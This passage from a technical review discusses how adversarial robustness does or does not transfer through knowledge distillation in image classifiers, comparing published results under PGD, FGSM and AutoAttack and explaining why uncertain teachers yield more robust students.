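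Distilling on clean images also does not reliably transfer a teacher's robustness to the student. A larger teacher with 45.75% accuracy under PGD produced a MobileNetV2 with 5.46%, and another with 56.61% produced one with 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%. Training the student on attacked images closed most of these gaps. The student of the 56.61% teacher then reached 50.42%, and the CIFAR-100 student reached 27.64%.

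### Four teachers and only clean images

A more recent method depends entirely on transfer through clean images. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, train four copies of a small network as teachers, one each on FGSM, two variants of FGSM, and PGD. A fifth copy then learns from clean images and a weighted average $p'$ of the teachers' soft labels:

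$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(y, q) + \alpha\tau^2\,\text{KL}(p', q), \qquad w_i = \frac{1 + \cos(v, z_i)}{\sum_k \big(1 + \cos(v, z_k)\big)}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the correct class, $q$ the distilled network's probabilities, and $\tau$ the temperature. The weight $w_i$ of teacher $i$ depends on how closely its logits $z_i$ align in direction with the distilled network's logits $v$.

The formula for these weights never uses the correct label, so a teacher that shares the distilled network's mistake gains weight. Ullah and colleagues nevertheless describe them as favouring the teachers that predict best. The weights also stay close to equal. If three teachers have a cosine of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.5, the first three get 0.26 each and the fourth gets 0.21.

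The reported accuracy is high. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the distilled network scored 90.77% under FGSM and 89.33% under PGD, compared with 17.33% and 9.11% for an undefended network. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, it scored 86.15% under FGSM and 88.47% under PGD.

Some of the figures are hard to believe. A network distilled from the PGD teacher alone scored 90.94% under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but only 40.91% under FGSM at the same $\epsilon$. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so a network that withstands it should also withstand FGSM. Three of the four networks distilled from a single teacher also match their teachers' accuracies to two decimal places on both clean and attacked images. Ullah and colleagues mention testing attacks on a cloned network. If they computed the adversarial examples on one network and tested another, the figures measure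 transfer and are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can read the distilled network.

They report no results for ordinary teachers or equal weights, and their ablation study varies only $\epsilon$, so it can't show whether the soft labels, the weighting or the test procedure produced the high scores. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that a student trained on clean images can gain robustness from its teacher, though this failed with some teachers.

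### AutoAttack and the teacher's confidence

Goldblum and colleagues did not publish plain FGSM results, but they tested iterative FGSM with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. Under this attack, their best MobileNetV2 kept 55.16% accuracy, against 50.82% for adversarial training alone. Raising PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the distilled network's accuracy only from 50.42% to 49.98%. The 20-step attack may already have succeeded on nearly every image where success was possible, but extra steps would also help little if the gradient were useless.

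AutoAttack can help to tell these apart. It is Croce and Hein's set of attacks, which includes one with the rescaling-proof loss and one that uses no gradient. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, report it for adversarially robust distillation (ARD) and four later versions of the method, each with two different teachers:

| Method | Confident teacher, PGD | Confident teacher, AutoAttack | Uncertain teacher, PGD | Uncertain teacher, AutoAttack |
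|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.51% | 40.07% | 54.14% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 42.01% | 40.49% | 52.90% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 40.26% | 38.40% | 54.30% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 42.20% | 40.51% | 56.41% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 46.33% | 43.91% | 57.09% | 52.73% |

Accuracy is 1.4 to 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Croce and Hein found a far larger drop on the network whose gradient had vanished, so these small differences indicate that PGD had a usable gradient and that most of the measured robustness is real.

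The choice of teacher made a difference of about 10 points on average, more than the choice of method. Lee and Chung found that, across a wide collection of published models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust distilled networks. They trace this to training images that a network of a given size cannot learn to classify robustly. When they trained 60 ResNet-18 networks in six ways, all 60 failed on the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 images.

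Their explanation uses a simplified problem with two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, where the sign of a network's output $f$ is its answer. The distilled network's loss on an attacked image is

$$\sigma(y f_T)\,\ell(y f_S) + \sigma(-y f_T)\,\ell(-y f_S)$$

with $f_T$ the teacher's output on the clean image and $f_S$ the distilled network's output on the attacked one. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns an output into a probability, and $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ is the loss. If the teacher is confident and right, the first weight is almost 1 and the second almost 0, so the loss is the same as with a hard label. The distilled network can then fit an image it cannot learn robustly only by memorising accidental details, which attackers can exploit. If the teacher is undecided, both weights are 1/2. The two terms then cancel at $f_S = 0$, and the network has no reason to memorise anything.

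Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network under strong assumptions. They also found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when they replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Across the five methods in the table, robust accuracy fell an average of 7.23 points from its peak to the end of training with the confident teacher, and 0.53 points with the uncertain one. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

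Papernot and colleagues argued that hard labels make a network overconfident about ambiguous images. Lee and Chung's results support a version of this argument for distilled networks trained on attacked images: soft labels help only if the teacher is unsure about the images the distilled network cannot learn.
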